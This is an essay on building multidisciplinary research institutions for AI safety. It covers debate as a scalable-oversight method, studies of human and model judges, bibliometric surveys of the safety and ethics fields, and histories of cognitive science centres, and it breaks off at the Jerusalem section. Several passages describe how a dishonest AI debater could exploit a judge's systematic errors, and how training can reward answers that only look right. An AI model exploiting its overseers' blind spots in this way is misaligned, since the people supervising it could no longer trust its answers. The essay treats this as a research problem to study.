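# How to build multidisciplinary research institutions for AI safety

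## What AI safety research is and what a mixed institution looks like

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm. One part of the field, alignment, tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Other parts study how systems respond to deliberately misleading inputs, how models produce their answers internally, which dangerous abilities models have, and what rules governments should adopt.

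Most AI safety researchers come from machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data. But many of the field's open questions are about people, such as what they want, how they judge an answer and when they stop paying attention. Psychologists, philosophers and economists have long studied such questions. A mixed institution is a centre, programme or standing group that employs or regularly brings together researchers from several disciplines to work on shared problems.

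Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend a wide definition that includes any project aiming to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI. Work on biased algorithms, privacy and misinformation would then belong to AI safety. They acknowledge that safety researchers often reserve the name for work on catastrophic risks from future systems. Research on fairness, accountability, privacy and the social effects of AI is usually called AI ethics, and it has largely separate venues and authors. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that where the field's boundary is drawn affects what people read and whom they work with. Whichever definition is better, a founder has to recruit from the two communities as they are.

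### An answer its user cannot check

*Cognitive Science*, a list of research questions from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of an AI model that writes a program for someone who cannot tell from reading the code whether it will run. Developers face the same problem because they train models partly on human judgements. People rate the model's outputs, and training pushes the model towards the kinds of output they rate highly. If a wrong answer looks right to the raters, training rewards it, even if the model has no intent to deceive. Researchers call the task of supervising systems that know more than their supervisors "scalable oversight".

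*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as one solution. Two AI systems argue for different answers, a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning system. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system recommends Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The first has no answer to this, so the judge picks Bali. The judge can decide by following the argument, without knowing anything about passport offices beforehand.

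The original argument for debate came from complexity theory, the mathematics of how much computation a problem requires. In the idealised version, the judge can take only a limited number of steps, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If both debaters play perfectly, this judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a similarly limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Mathematicians believe that this class is much larger than what the judge could settle alone.

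Irving, Christiano and Amodei wrote that significant further research was needed to learn whether debate works with human judges. Irving and Askell suggested that debate might improve the answers of good judges and worsen those of bad ones, though they called this only an intuition.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments on human judges. The 507 participants considered scientific and technological developments that few non-experts know well, and by design about half began with a false belief about the topic. After they read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Debate helped,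 but people's accuracy was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

The same study tested AI models as judges, with mixed results. Without planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall was not statistically significant. A laboratory that tested debate only on model judges could not have inferred from these results how people would do.

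Simpler remedies have worked less well. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a model was usually but not always correct. In one study, participants could research the model's answers online, and they became more confident in its answers, even the wrong ones. In the other, reading arguments for both sides helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. The model was an early version of GPT-4, so the accuracy figures are out of date, but people's tendency to look for confirmation is less likely to have changed.

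AI systems that do alignment research themselves may not remove the need for this work. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of tasks without clear criteria for success, on which human judgement errs systematically. People would then have to check the automated research with the same faulty judgement that it was meant to make up for.

### Two ways of combining disciplines

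In multidisciplinary work, several disciplines study one subject, each with its own methods. In the human experiments that Irving and Askell proposed, for example, people play the AI debaters and other people judge. A social scientist can design and run the study without any background in machine learning, and machine learning researchers then use the results when they design the training.

Interdisciplinary work combines concepts and methods from different disciplines. *Facilitating Interdisciplinary Research* (2005), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, counts work as interdisciplinary only if it involves an "integration and synthesis of ideas and methods" and excludes work that merely pastes two disciplines together.

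Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, shows what this can mean. He wants a proof that a debate procedure is safe, given some assumption about the human judge. His candidate assumption is that the judge errs on at most a small share of questions, and that nobody knows which ones:

Pr<sub>x∼μ</sub>[the judge is wrong about x] ≤ ε

Here μ describes how often each question x comes up, and ε is the largest error rate that the proof allows. The assumption has to be plausible and testable by experiment, and a mathematician has to be able to build a useful procedure on it. A theorist working alone might choose an assumption that makes the proof easy but is false of people, while a psychologist might measure errors in a form that no proof can use. One of the first readers to comment asked how anyone would choose a value for ε, which can't be done by algebra alone.

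*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) has a similar construction. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the human carries out the check incorrectly. Both rates must be supplied for each application.

Someone building an institution doesn't have to prefer interdisciplinary work, which takes longer because people have to learn one another's methods and vocabulary. The error-rate proof requires it, but the experiments with human debaters can go ahead without it.

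### The forms a mixed institution takes

A researcher's home discipline is the one they trained in and whose departments would hire or promote them. An institution's host is the university, faculty or other body that houses it and controls its appointments and accounts. The outlines below describe how the main forms work, though individual institutions vary.

| Form | Who appoints the researchers | Who pays | How long it lasts | Where a researcher goes afterwards |
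|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre inside one faculty | The faculty, usually by its own disciplines' standards | The faculty and outside grants | Years or decades, while the faculty supports it | Posts in that faculty's disciplines; people from elsewhere have a harder time |
| Centre across faculties | Departments, sometimes jointly with the centre | The university's central budget and outside grants | Often permanent | Back to the home department, where many keep a post throughout |
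| Independent institute | Its own director and board | Donors, foundations or a government | As long as its funders continue | Companies, government or other institutes; a university if the home discipline values the work |
| Time-limited fellowship | The organisation that runs it | Usually donors or foundations, through stipends | Months to a few years for each fellow | Back to a degree or post, or on to a job in AI safety |
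| Grant programme across many universities | Each university; the funder chooses projects | A foundation or public research funder | The length of the grants, usually a few years | Permanent staff stay where they are; staff on grant money need another post |
| Working group | Organisers invite members, who keep their jobs | Members' employers pay salaries; a host or funder pays for meetings | Until the group has dealt with its question | Members continue in their existing jobs |

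The pattern for university centres draws on information that a National Academies committee collected on about 100 interdisciplinary groups and centres. Groups of fewer than ten people tended to be loosely managed, with members who had other commitments in their own disciplines. Large centres tended to be permanent, with directors who reported directly to the university's vice president for research or an equivalent. Some hired professors jointly with departments, but they still belonged to the departments.

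Founders may give the last column too little attention. A psychologist might spend three years at a centre inside a computer science faculty and publish at machine learning conferences. If she then applies to a psychology department, the committee may not know the conferences or how to judge the papers. The National Academies found that traditions and policies on hiring, promotion and tenure hinder this kind of work at many institutions. Members of a working group avoid this risk because they keep their existing jobs, but the group gets only the hours their employers can spare.

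Mixed institutions for AI safety already take several forms. PIBBSS runs a fellowship for researchers from other disciplines. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* describes a grant programme that supports academic and non-profit researchers. An early working group grew out of a workshop at Stanford University's Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019) reports that the company's researchers continued to meet regularly with the workshop's organisers to discuss social science and alignment.

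### How AI safety came by its institutions

In the 2000s AI safety was mainly the concern of a few small organisations outside computer science departments. These included the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which philosophers led, and the Californian non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Computer science groups later took up the subject, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. Harding and Kirk-Giannini credit a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues with setting the early technical agenda. The paper described the problem as unintended harmful behaviour in real systems, which machine learning researchers could study in their own experiments. Company laboratories became the main site of the work on the largest models. Schmidt Sciences still describes them that way, and adds that commercial incentives for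 basic safety science are often weak. Governments have since founded their own institutes, including AISI in Britain and a US counterpart.

Company and government laboratories may suit a mix of disciplines because, as the National Academies observe, they organise by problem, unlike universities, and can reorganise when the problem changes. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would hire social scientists to work full time on alignment. Yet *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues for a workshop at the Cognitive Science Society's 2026 meeting, still describes cognitive science's role in shaping advanced AI as limited. The organisers are advocates for the discipline, which is a reason to discount that claim somewhat. Two of the five hold posts at both AISI and a university, and such joint posts are one way to bring in a discipline without asking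 its members to give up their place in it.

### What the builder wants from the mixture

Someone building a multidisciplinary institution first needs problems that a single discipline would miss. Machine learning researchers usually test a model by scoring its outputs on a set of inputs, which cannot detect changes in the user. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) argues that safety research should study real interactions and treat users' psychological and behavioural responses as a subject in their own right. If months of conversation with a model change what a person wants, the model may be satisfying wishes it helped to produce. An engineer who treats preferences as fixed has no reason to look for this effect.

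The mixture should also supply methods. AISI asks, for instance, how to keep a human auditor alert when nearly everything on the screen is harmless and the rare exception could be a catastrophe. It also asks whether pooling several people's ratings, weighted by how confident each person is, would give a better training signal. Carro and colleagues have a first result on the second question, with an idea from research on collective judgement. When they combined individual judges' answers into confidence-weighted group votes, accuracy after debate reached 65.3%, the highest figure for any of their human protocols. (They calculated this from answers they had already collected, so a fresh experiment should confirm it.)

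A machine learning group can sometimes learn the methods it needs from another field. The National Academies call this borrowing, and biologists borrowed the electron microscope from physics without founding a mixed institution. Borrowing works best when the group already knows which tool it lacks. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists five weak points in human supervision: biased judgement that shifts with context, values that differ between people, limited attention, difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and the inability to verify work beyond one's expertise. No single technique addresses all five, and someone has to recognise which weakness is at work in a given case.

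Irving and Askell doubted that a machine learning background was enough to run the experiments they had in mind. They asked for experimental psychologists, cognitive scientists, economists and political scientists, and researchers from neighbouring fields such as neuroscience and law. A laboratory that advertises at machine learning conferences and ranks applicants by their machine learning papers will find few of these people.

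## Deciding which disciplines are missing

Before recruiting from other disciplines, a founder should check which ones AI safety research already includes. Studies of the field give only a partial answer, because some cover who writes with whom, others what researchers publish, and others what researchers would do if they could. A founder also has to ask what a particular problem requires, since a discipline that is rare in the field may be of no use to it.

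### How narrow the field is

AI safety's reputation for narrowness comes largely from its social origins. Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They treat it as an epistemic community, a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, and analysed its web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, research papers, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), the far future and threats to human survival have merged into a single community whose recruiting and research reinforce each other. For example, a student might join a university reading group, take career advice from people in the community, find a job at an AI company and then read safety papers on the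 community's forums.

This describes how a community works and gives no percentages. Ahmed was more specific about disciplines in *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an interview on the philosophy podcast Overthink. The people her team noticed had studied computer science and engineering, statistics and mathematics, with some philosophy and physics. She did not list psychology or the social sciences. But her team began with the FTX Future Fund, a now-closed grant-maker tied to effective altruism, so her list describes people near that movement in about 2022. Ahmed is also a critic of the movement.

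AI research began with a broader mix of disciplines. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* points out that neuroscientists and psychologists were among those who introduced the first artificial neural networks. According to the article, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its drawbacks.

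The peer-reviewed literature looks different. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, searched two large multidisciplinary research indexes for papers that combined terms for AI or machine learning with variants of "safe", "robust" or "align". The search, completed on 1 November 2023, found 2,666 papers, and following the references around 11 influential papers added 117 more. After screening, they kept 383 and sorted them into eight groups by the risk each paper addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as wrongly labelled training data. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, included the papers that discuss existential risk directly.

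A wide range of risks doesn't imply a wide range of disciplines, though. The most common method in these papers was to develop an algorithm and test it on data. About 10% offered algorithms with mathematical proofs, and a small category was purely philosophical. None of the categories Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh describe consists of experiments on people. Their search terms favoured papers on noisy data, because "robust" is an everyday word in statistics and engineering. The search also largely missed preprints, company reports and forum posts, where the community Ahmed's team studied does much of its publishing. The two studies probably describe mostly different people, but computing and mathematics dominate in both.

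Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied the overlap between AI safety and AI ethics research. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025, then used 114 safety keywords, 102 ethics keywords and a check by a language model to narrow these to 6,442. Only 609 of the remaining papers (9.5%) matched keywords from both lists.

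Their best-known result is that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community. For safety researchers alone the figure is 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. It may look odd that the total is higher than both parts, but the figures fit together if there are only two kinds of author. A rate of 73.5% means about 2.77 collaborations inside safety for each one that crosses over, and 68.2% means about 2.14 inside ethics. Then:

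(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) ≈ 83.1%

So the calculation apparently leaves out the mixed authors or assigns each of them to a side. That matters because mixed authors make up 51.0% of the 4,564 people in the network, which includes only authors with at least two papers. Half of the regular contributors have touched both subjects. (The bar is low, since one keyword from the other list is enough to make an author mixed.)

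Roytburg and Miller also conclude that a few people connect the safety and ethics communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two. However, the figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this concentration does not depend on which authors have which label. Their evidence on the distance between the communities is stronger. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs are within five co-author links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled.

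The same data gives a rough idea of the field's size. Roytburg and Miller found 20,690 authors, of whom 9,634 had written only about safety. But 78% of the 20,690 appear just once, and only 1,233 people had at least two papers and wrote only about safety. These figures cover only conference authors, so they omit people in the field who don't publish or who publish only in journals, preprints or company reports.

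For a founder, the main limitation of these labels is that they record topics rather than training. An ethics author at a machine learning conference may well be a computer scientist, and hiring that author would leave the institution's mix of disciplines unchanged. A founder can get better evidence with little effort by taking the fifty or so papers closest to the institution's intended problem and looking up what their authors trained in.

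### Who studies people, and who would like to

Keywords and co-authors can't show why a kind of research is rare. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics about human research, and interviewed 17 of them. Human research means collecting data directly from people by experiment, survey, interview or fieldwork. Of the 93, 32 worked mainly in technical research, 26 in sociotechnical research (psychology, social science and the study of how people use computers), 25 in governance and 10 in normative work. The normative group, mostly philosophers and ethicists, was too small to include in the main statistical comparisons.

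Participants rated how often they did various kinds of human research and how much they would incorporate each kind into their work. The second rating was higher on average in every group and for every kind of research. Sociotechnical researchers gave the highest ratings on both questions. The only clear preference between methods was for studies in real settings over laboratory studies.

The direction of this gap is believable, but its size is hard to interpret. Answers to the first question ranged from "never" to "always" and answers to the second from "definitely not" to "definitely", so the gap is a measure of willingness minus a measure of frequency. It also takes little effort to say one would run a field study, compared with the year it may take to run one.

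Bo and colleagues then described four risks: programmers losing their skills, small languages disappearing, biased decisions by AI tools, and human extinction. For each, participants rated the usefulness of some methods that involve people and some that don't. Sociotechnical researchers preferred the human methods by an estimated 0.74 points on a five-point scale. The preference was weaker by 0.32 points among technical researchers, by 0.33 when the risk lay in the future, and by 0.38 when it was less severe. If these effects simply add up, technical researchers still prefer human methods by about 0.4 points for a severe problem that exists today, but are close to indifferent for a severe future problem, the kind that much of AI safety is concerned with.

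Technical researchers also reported collaborating across areas less often than the sociotechnical and governance groups did, even though 77 of the 93 participants identified with more than one research area. The differences from both groups were statistically significant.

The barrier ratings are the most useful part for someone deciding whom to hire. Participants rated how much each barrier affected their ability to do human research, from zero (no impact) to four (high impact). Lack of time had the highest average, 2.6. The table gives most of the others.

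| Barrier | All | Technical | Sociotechnical | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Not knowing how to do it | 1.6 | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.9 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| Doubts about its usefulness or robustness | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
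| Ethics approval | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Effect on career | 0.93 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Technical researchers are more likely than sociotechnical ones to avoid research with human participants because they don't know how to do it, prefer to use data they already have, or find ethics approval a burden. Doubt about the value of such research is no more of an obstacle for them than for sociotechnical researchers. An institution could address all three barriers by hiring one or two people who know the methods and the approval process, without having to argue that the methods are legitimate.

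The interviews give examples of the obstacles to human research. One researcher lost a major grant and could not run a fully planned neuroscience study of people working with AI, which would have cost about $300,000. Another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. Several described supervisors who discouraged human research, and one doctoral student was fitting such questions into a thesis that would still look like ordinary AI research. Interviewees, including some who favour human research, were also sceptical of its quality, complaining of badly controlled experiments and vague measures of concepts such as trust.

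Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which deliberately brings the two communities together. They found other participants through social media and by searching for people who had written prominent papers. They argue that researchers who resist human research were less likely to take part, so the true differences between groups are probably larger than the survey shows. That is plausible for collaboration, but the same bias means that the wider field probably values human research less than the participants do. Only seven participants worked in industry, so the survey provides little evidence about company laboratories. Bo and colleagues disclose that they all do human research.

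### From a problem to its disciplines

To decide whom to hire, a founder can take a proposed solution to a problem, write down what would have to be true for it to work, and ask who has the training to find out. This is more informative than looking for disciplines that are rare in AI safety. Sociologists may be rare, but so are geologists, and rarity alone doesn't show that a discipline is needed. Founders who don't have a problem yet can start from a published list, such as the research areas of AISI's Alignment Project.

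AI debate, in which two systems argue before a human judge, is a good case to work through. Irving and Askell used it in 2019 to argue that AI safety needs social scientists.

Complexity theory has to settle which questions a judge could decide this way in principle. Call the question q, the first debater's statements a₁, a₂ and so on, and the opponent's b₁, b₂ and so on. The judge J reads the exchange and returns 1 if the first debater wins. The first debater can force a win if:

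∃a₁ ∀b₁ ∃a₂ ∀b₂ … J(q, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, …) = 1

In words, the first debater can make an opening statement, and then answer whatever the opponent replies in each round, so that the judge eventually sides with them. With one statement and no reply, the judge can confirm only claims that come with a short, checkable proof, a class of problems called NP. Each extra round appears to let the judge settle harder questions, and if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question, debate covers all of PSPACE, the much larger class described earlier. The judge still reads only one of the enormous number of possible exchanges.

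The proof needs debaters who always find the best statement and a judge who never errs. People do err, and a low average error rate is not enough. Suppose a debate could end in 1,000 different ways and the judge would decide wrongly in ten of them. If a dishonest debater can steer the debate to one of those ten, it wins, even though the judge would be right in the other 99%. Irving's proposed assumption about the judge therefore has a second part, that nobody knows which questions the judge gets wrong.

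Psychologists have to find out whether that is true of people. It may well not be, because human errors follow patterns. Recchia and colleagues observed a tendency to look for confirmation, which a debater could learn to exploit. Experiments on human judges so far, including those of Carro and colleagues, mostly measure average accuracy, but a proof requires knowing how badly judges do against a debater trained specifically to beat them. An experimenter could compare such a debater with an ordinary one, using the same judges and questions. Designing that experiment requires someone who knows how to keep participants from guessing its purpose and how many participants it needs.

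Whether real systems argue well enough is a question for machine learning. A trained model may miss the flaw in its opponent's case, and a dishonest debater could exploit this with an argument so long that neither side can find the false step. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistake, in which case neither will challenge it. Machine learning researchers also have a reason to replace human judges with models, which are cheaper and faster. Carro and colleagues had mixed results with model judges, so a laboratory would have to compare each new one with human judges before relying on it.

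All of this assumes that the question has a right answer. That is a safe assumption for a question about a chemical reaction, but the right choice between Alaska and Bali depends partly on what the traveller values, and she may not have made up her mind. Irving and Askell drew on the idea of reflective equilibrium from moral philosophy, which a person reaches when their judgements about particular cases no longer conflict with their general principles. The right answer would then be roughly the one she would give after enough reflection. Philosophers have to say how much reflection is enough, which influences on her thinking are legitimate, and what to do if two careful people would end up disagreeing. Until someone has answered these questions, at least provisionally, a psychologist can't score a judge's answers about values as right or wrong.

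The analysis also gives an order for hiring. Debate about factual questions can go ahead without a philosopher. The theorist and the psychologist have to talk early, because the theorist needs an assumption that the psychologist can test. Lawyers can wait until someone wants to use debate for a legally regulated decision.

Safety engineers are easier to overlook. If a company wanted to rely on a system trained by debate, someone would have to decide how much evidence is enough. Aviation engineers have long experience of showing that something will not happen, since their design target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that alignment needs evidence of this kind, although no comparable number makes sense for it yet. In a pilot study, he found that none of ten alignment papers cited an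 independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break the result. Only one person read the papers, and with a sample this small, the true share of papers citing such evidence could be as high as 28%.

The list of missing disciplines depends on the problem. AISI's question about how to keep a human auditor alert, for example, calls for psychologists who study attention but probably not for complexity theorists.

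### The case against widening

One worry is that researchers from new disciplines will bring in work that has little to do with AI safety. A psychologist who already studies students' attitudes to chatbots could relabel the work as AI safety, especially under the broad definition that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend. Enough projects like this would use up money and attention without helping anyone to supervise a powerful system. Bo and colleagues warn of a similar problem, "human-washing", in which researchers add human participants to a study to make it look valid, without the care that would make it so. Technical work can have the same problem. Roytburg and Miller mention that critics accuse researchers of "safetywashing" when benchmark scores stand in for a judgement about what is acceptable. A founder can ask of every project, whatever its discipline, which decision about training, testing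 or releasing a model would change if the result came out the other way. The attitudes study would probably fail this test, and so would a fair number of benchmarks.

A second objection is that technical work may be the bottleneck. If the field mainly lacks people who can build and test safety methods, a psychologist's salary would do more good if it paid for an engineer. *Now what? Why field builders need more skin in the game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes a related complaint about people who devote themselves to expanding the field. It grants that bringing in more people is valuable, but points out that if everyone did only this, nobody would be left to do the research. The costs that Bo and colleagues' interviewees gave also favour technical work, though the figure of $1,000 for a computational paper presumably leaves out salaries. One interviewee noted that companies update models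 too often to test every version with people.

This objection is right about some problems. A team tracing how a model stores facts internally may gain little from a psychologist. The objection seems wrong for debate, because the theorists need a fact about human judges that more engineering can't supply. Frequent updates also matter less for debate, since the experiments are about people's errors, which change more slowly than models do. The ratings of barriers suggest that an institution may need only a few psychologists. If technical researchers mostly lack know-how, one experimental psychologist could support several technical projects.

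Others object that merging AI safety with AI ethics would obscure real differences. According to Roytburg and Miller, ethics researchers argue that attention to unlikely catastrophes takes talent and money away from harms that people already suffer, often people with little power, while from the safety side's engineering perspective, calls for justice or inclusion can be too general to build into a model. Roytburg and Miller regard the two positions as complementary and propose shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model both to resist attempts to break its safeguards and to treat groups fairly. Such a benchmark would still need a rule for models that do well on one half and badly on the other, and that rule would have to take a position on what the two communities disagree about.

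Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, distinguish four ways the communities deal with each other. They can try to discredit each other, refuse to engage, or pursue separate agendas while acknowledging each other only in words. They can also map their disagreements openly and work together where they have common ground, without suppressing what they can't resolve. This fourth way, called critical bridging, seems the best model for an institution. Differences in power also matter. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees said of the 2026 conference that "the safety groups have money and presence", so the safety groups could end up taking over if the communities merged.

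An institution can add disciplines without merging the two fields. The psychologist in the debate example doesn't have to take a position on whether present or future harms matter more. A founder can also hire ethics researchers for what they know, such as how to involve affected communities in a system's design, without resolving the larger disagreement.

The hardest objection to answer is that a university centre planned today might open after the most important decisions have been made. Such a centre can take years to set up, and if developers are right, AI systems will soon do much of their research for them. One reply is that expertise in human error would then matter more, because people would still have to check the automated work, but that doesn't mean a new centre could supply the expertise in time.

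A founder who takes short timelines seriously should therefore begin with people who are already trained and with forms of organization that can start quickly. An experimental psychologist can join a debate project for a year without retraining in machine learning, and a working group can meet before anyone has agreed on a building or a host. Training a new generation of researchers in both fields will help mainly if timelines are longer. It may still be worth doing, since nobody knows how long the work will take, but founders shouldn't delay the first experiments on human judges until those researchers are trained.

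## Choosing a form from the record of earlier mixed centres

After identifying the disciplines a problem needs, a founder has to decide how to organise them. AI safety's mixed institutions are mostly too young to offer much guidance, but other fields have been combining psychology, computing, mathematics and philosophy since about 1960. Much of this experience comes from cognitive science, in which psychologists, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists study the mind together.

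The tables below compare six centres. The centres at Harvard, Edinburgh, Sussex and Stanford are part of the history of cognitive science. The centre in Jerusalem studies rational decisions, and the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico studies complex systems such as economies and ecosystems. The first table shows how each centre began and who paid for it.

| Centre | Who started it and why | Main disciplines | Who paid |
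|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Cognitive Studies, Harvard (1960) | Psychologists Jerome Bruner and George Miller, to study thought at a time when many American experimenters studied only behaviour | Psychology and linguistics, with visitors from mathematics, biology and elsewhere | The university; the Carnegie and Ford foundations |
| Edinburgh's AI and cognitive science groups (from 1963) | Donald Michie, to build intelligent machines; Christopher Longuet-Higgins later led the School of Epistemics, to study how people gain knowledge | Computing, psychology, linguistics, philosophy | The university and British research councils |
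| Cognitive Studies Programme, Sussex (1974), later the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences (COGS) | Max Clowes, Aaron Sloman, Margaret Boden and Alistair Chalmers, to teach the study of the mind with the help of computing | AI, philosophy, psychology; later neuroscience | The university, research councils and companies |
| Center for the Study of Language and Information (CSLI), Stanford (1983) | Researchers at Stanford and two nearby laboratories, to explain how people and computers use language and information | Linguistics, philosophy, logic, computer science | The System Development Foundation, then other grants and companies |
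| Santa Fe Institute (1984) | George Cowan and other scientists, many from Los Alamos National Laboratory, to study problems that university departments split up | Physics, biology, economics, computing | Foundations, government, companies and private donors |
| Center for the Study of Rationality, Jerusalem (1991) | Yoram Ben-Porat, president of the Hebrew University, to connect people already studying decisions | Eleven departments, including mathematics, economics, psychology, computer science and philosophy | The university, through members' salaries, and probably donors |

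The second table covers how the centres worked and what became of them.

| Centre | Who held the appointments | Teaching | Research | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | Harvard's departments | Trained graduate students | Grammar, perception and children's thinking | Closed in 1972 |
| Edinburgh | University departments and units | Degrees | An assembly robot, a programming language, later work on speech and language | The university merged the groups with computer science in 1998 |
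| Sussex | A larger school at first, then COGS itself | Undergraduate and postgraduate degrees | Computer vision, philosophy of mind, robots with evolved controllers | Lost its status as a school in the early 2000s; a centre and a joint teaching programme remain |
| Stanford | Stanford's departments and the two laboratories | A related Stanford degree, Symbolic Systems | Theories of meaning and grammar | Continues |
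| Santa Fe | A small resident faculty; many outside members keep university posts | Summer schools, no degrees | Simulated markets, artificial life, laws of biological scaling | Continues |
| Jerusalem | Members' home departments | Postgraduate programmes alongside home degrees | Game theory in economics, law, biology and computing | Continues |

Sussex and Jerusalem are the most useful models for AI safety. Between them they brought together AI researchers, psychologists, philosophers, mathematicians and economists, which is close to the mix of disciplines that a project on AI debate needs. But Sussex built a school with its own staff and students, while Jerusalem left its members in their departments.

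### Sussex: from a teaching programme to a school

AI research at Sussex began in the School of Biological Sciences in the mid-1960s. Husbands and O'Shea's *Coevolution of Biological and Computational Sciences at Sussex* traces most of it to a psychology laboratory under Stuart Sutherland, who wanted to model brain processes on computers. The school's dean, John Maynard Smith, a biologist who had trained as an engineer, encouraged Sutherland. Maynard Smith had learned from cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, which the Macy conferences had promoted in the United States.

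Sussex also attracted Max Clowes, who worked on how computers could interpret pictures. He and Sutherland seem not to have got on. Maynard Smith spoke of a "Clowes-Sutherland exclusion principle", apparently a joke about the rule in physics that two electrons can't occupy the same state, and Husbands and O'Shea list it among the reasons for the new programme. Founders reading official histories may want to remember that a quarrel can shape an institution as much as an intellectual plan does.

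In a talk to the Computer Conservation Society (2002), the philosopher Aaron Sloman described returning to Sussex in October 1973 and starting an undergraduate programme in cognitive studies with Clowes, the psychologist Alistair Chalmers and Margaret Boden. Boden, a philosopher who had also studied psychology, had been writing about AI at Sussex without Sloman knowing.

According to Sloman's tribute to Clowes, the programme began as a cross-disciplinary undergraduate programme within the School of Social Studies, so it didn't need a new institution at first. It became a separate School of Cognitive Sciences a few years after Clowes died, and then expanded into COGS. So the founders had taught together for about ten years before they had their own school.

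Once COGS became a school, it could choose its own staff. In *Memories of Maggie Boden*, Husbands describes his 1988 interview there for a junior lectureship in AI. Boden, a philosopher, chaired the panel as dean. A computer science department would have been unlikely to put a philosopher in charge of the panel, and it might have been less interested in a candidate whose work also drew on biology.

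Programming suited a school that studied the mind, because a program needs exact instructions. A philosopher may say that people recognise a cup by its shape, but to write a program that does this, she has to decide how it finds edges, which edges belong together, and what happens when a hand hides the handle. A psychologist in the same school can then compare the program's mistakes with people's.

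According to *Can we make the legal system accessible for all?*, an issue of the University of Sussex's newsletter, Sussex was the first university to combine philosophy, psychology and computing in a degree, at both undergraduate and postgraduate level. The claim to be first comes from the university's own tribute to a founder, which is not a neutral source, but the degrees show that the teaching had gone beyond a few optional courses.

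Biology rejoined the interdisciplinary work at Sussex around 1990. Sussex beat Cambridge in the final round of a national competition to host a centre for the neuroscience of simple animals. Meanwhile, researchers in COGS were using ideas from evolution to design robots. The groups attended each other's seminars, and in 1996 they set up the Centre for Computational Neuroscience and Robotics. They hoped to use the small neural networks of insects and molluscs, which evolution had already tested, as models for controlling mobile robots.

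Its organisation is worth copying. A university research fund paid much of the cost for the first three years, which gave the centre time to win outside grants. It also had its own laboratories and offices, so biologists and AI researchers met outside seminars. Husbands and O'Shea credit its early success mostly to its closeness to the neuroscience centre and the staff the two centres shared. They led the bid for the joint centre, so their praise is unsurprising, but it later attracted several million pounds in research funding.

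COGS owed much to Sussex, which grouped its staff into large schools instead of conventional departments. Luke, a former staff member who blogs, recalls a corridor with sociologists, philosophers, geographers, political scientists and social psychologists. A vice-chancellor who was an economist later dismantled the system. Luke thinks the economists, who mostly had the top floor to themselves, had never really accepted it.

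The school disappeared when the university reorganised in the early 2000s. The University of Sussex's *People news* describes COGS as continuing in the Centre for Cognitive Science, and the university reports that members of the centre help to run an interdisciplinary teaching programme. COGS had been relatively easy to found because Sussex already organised people in mixed schools, but this also made it vulnerable when the university stopped doing so. A founder at a university with strong departments would face the difficulty when setting up the school rather than later.

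### Jerusalem: a centre whose members keep their departments

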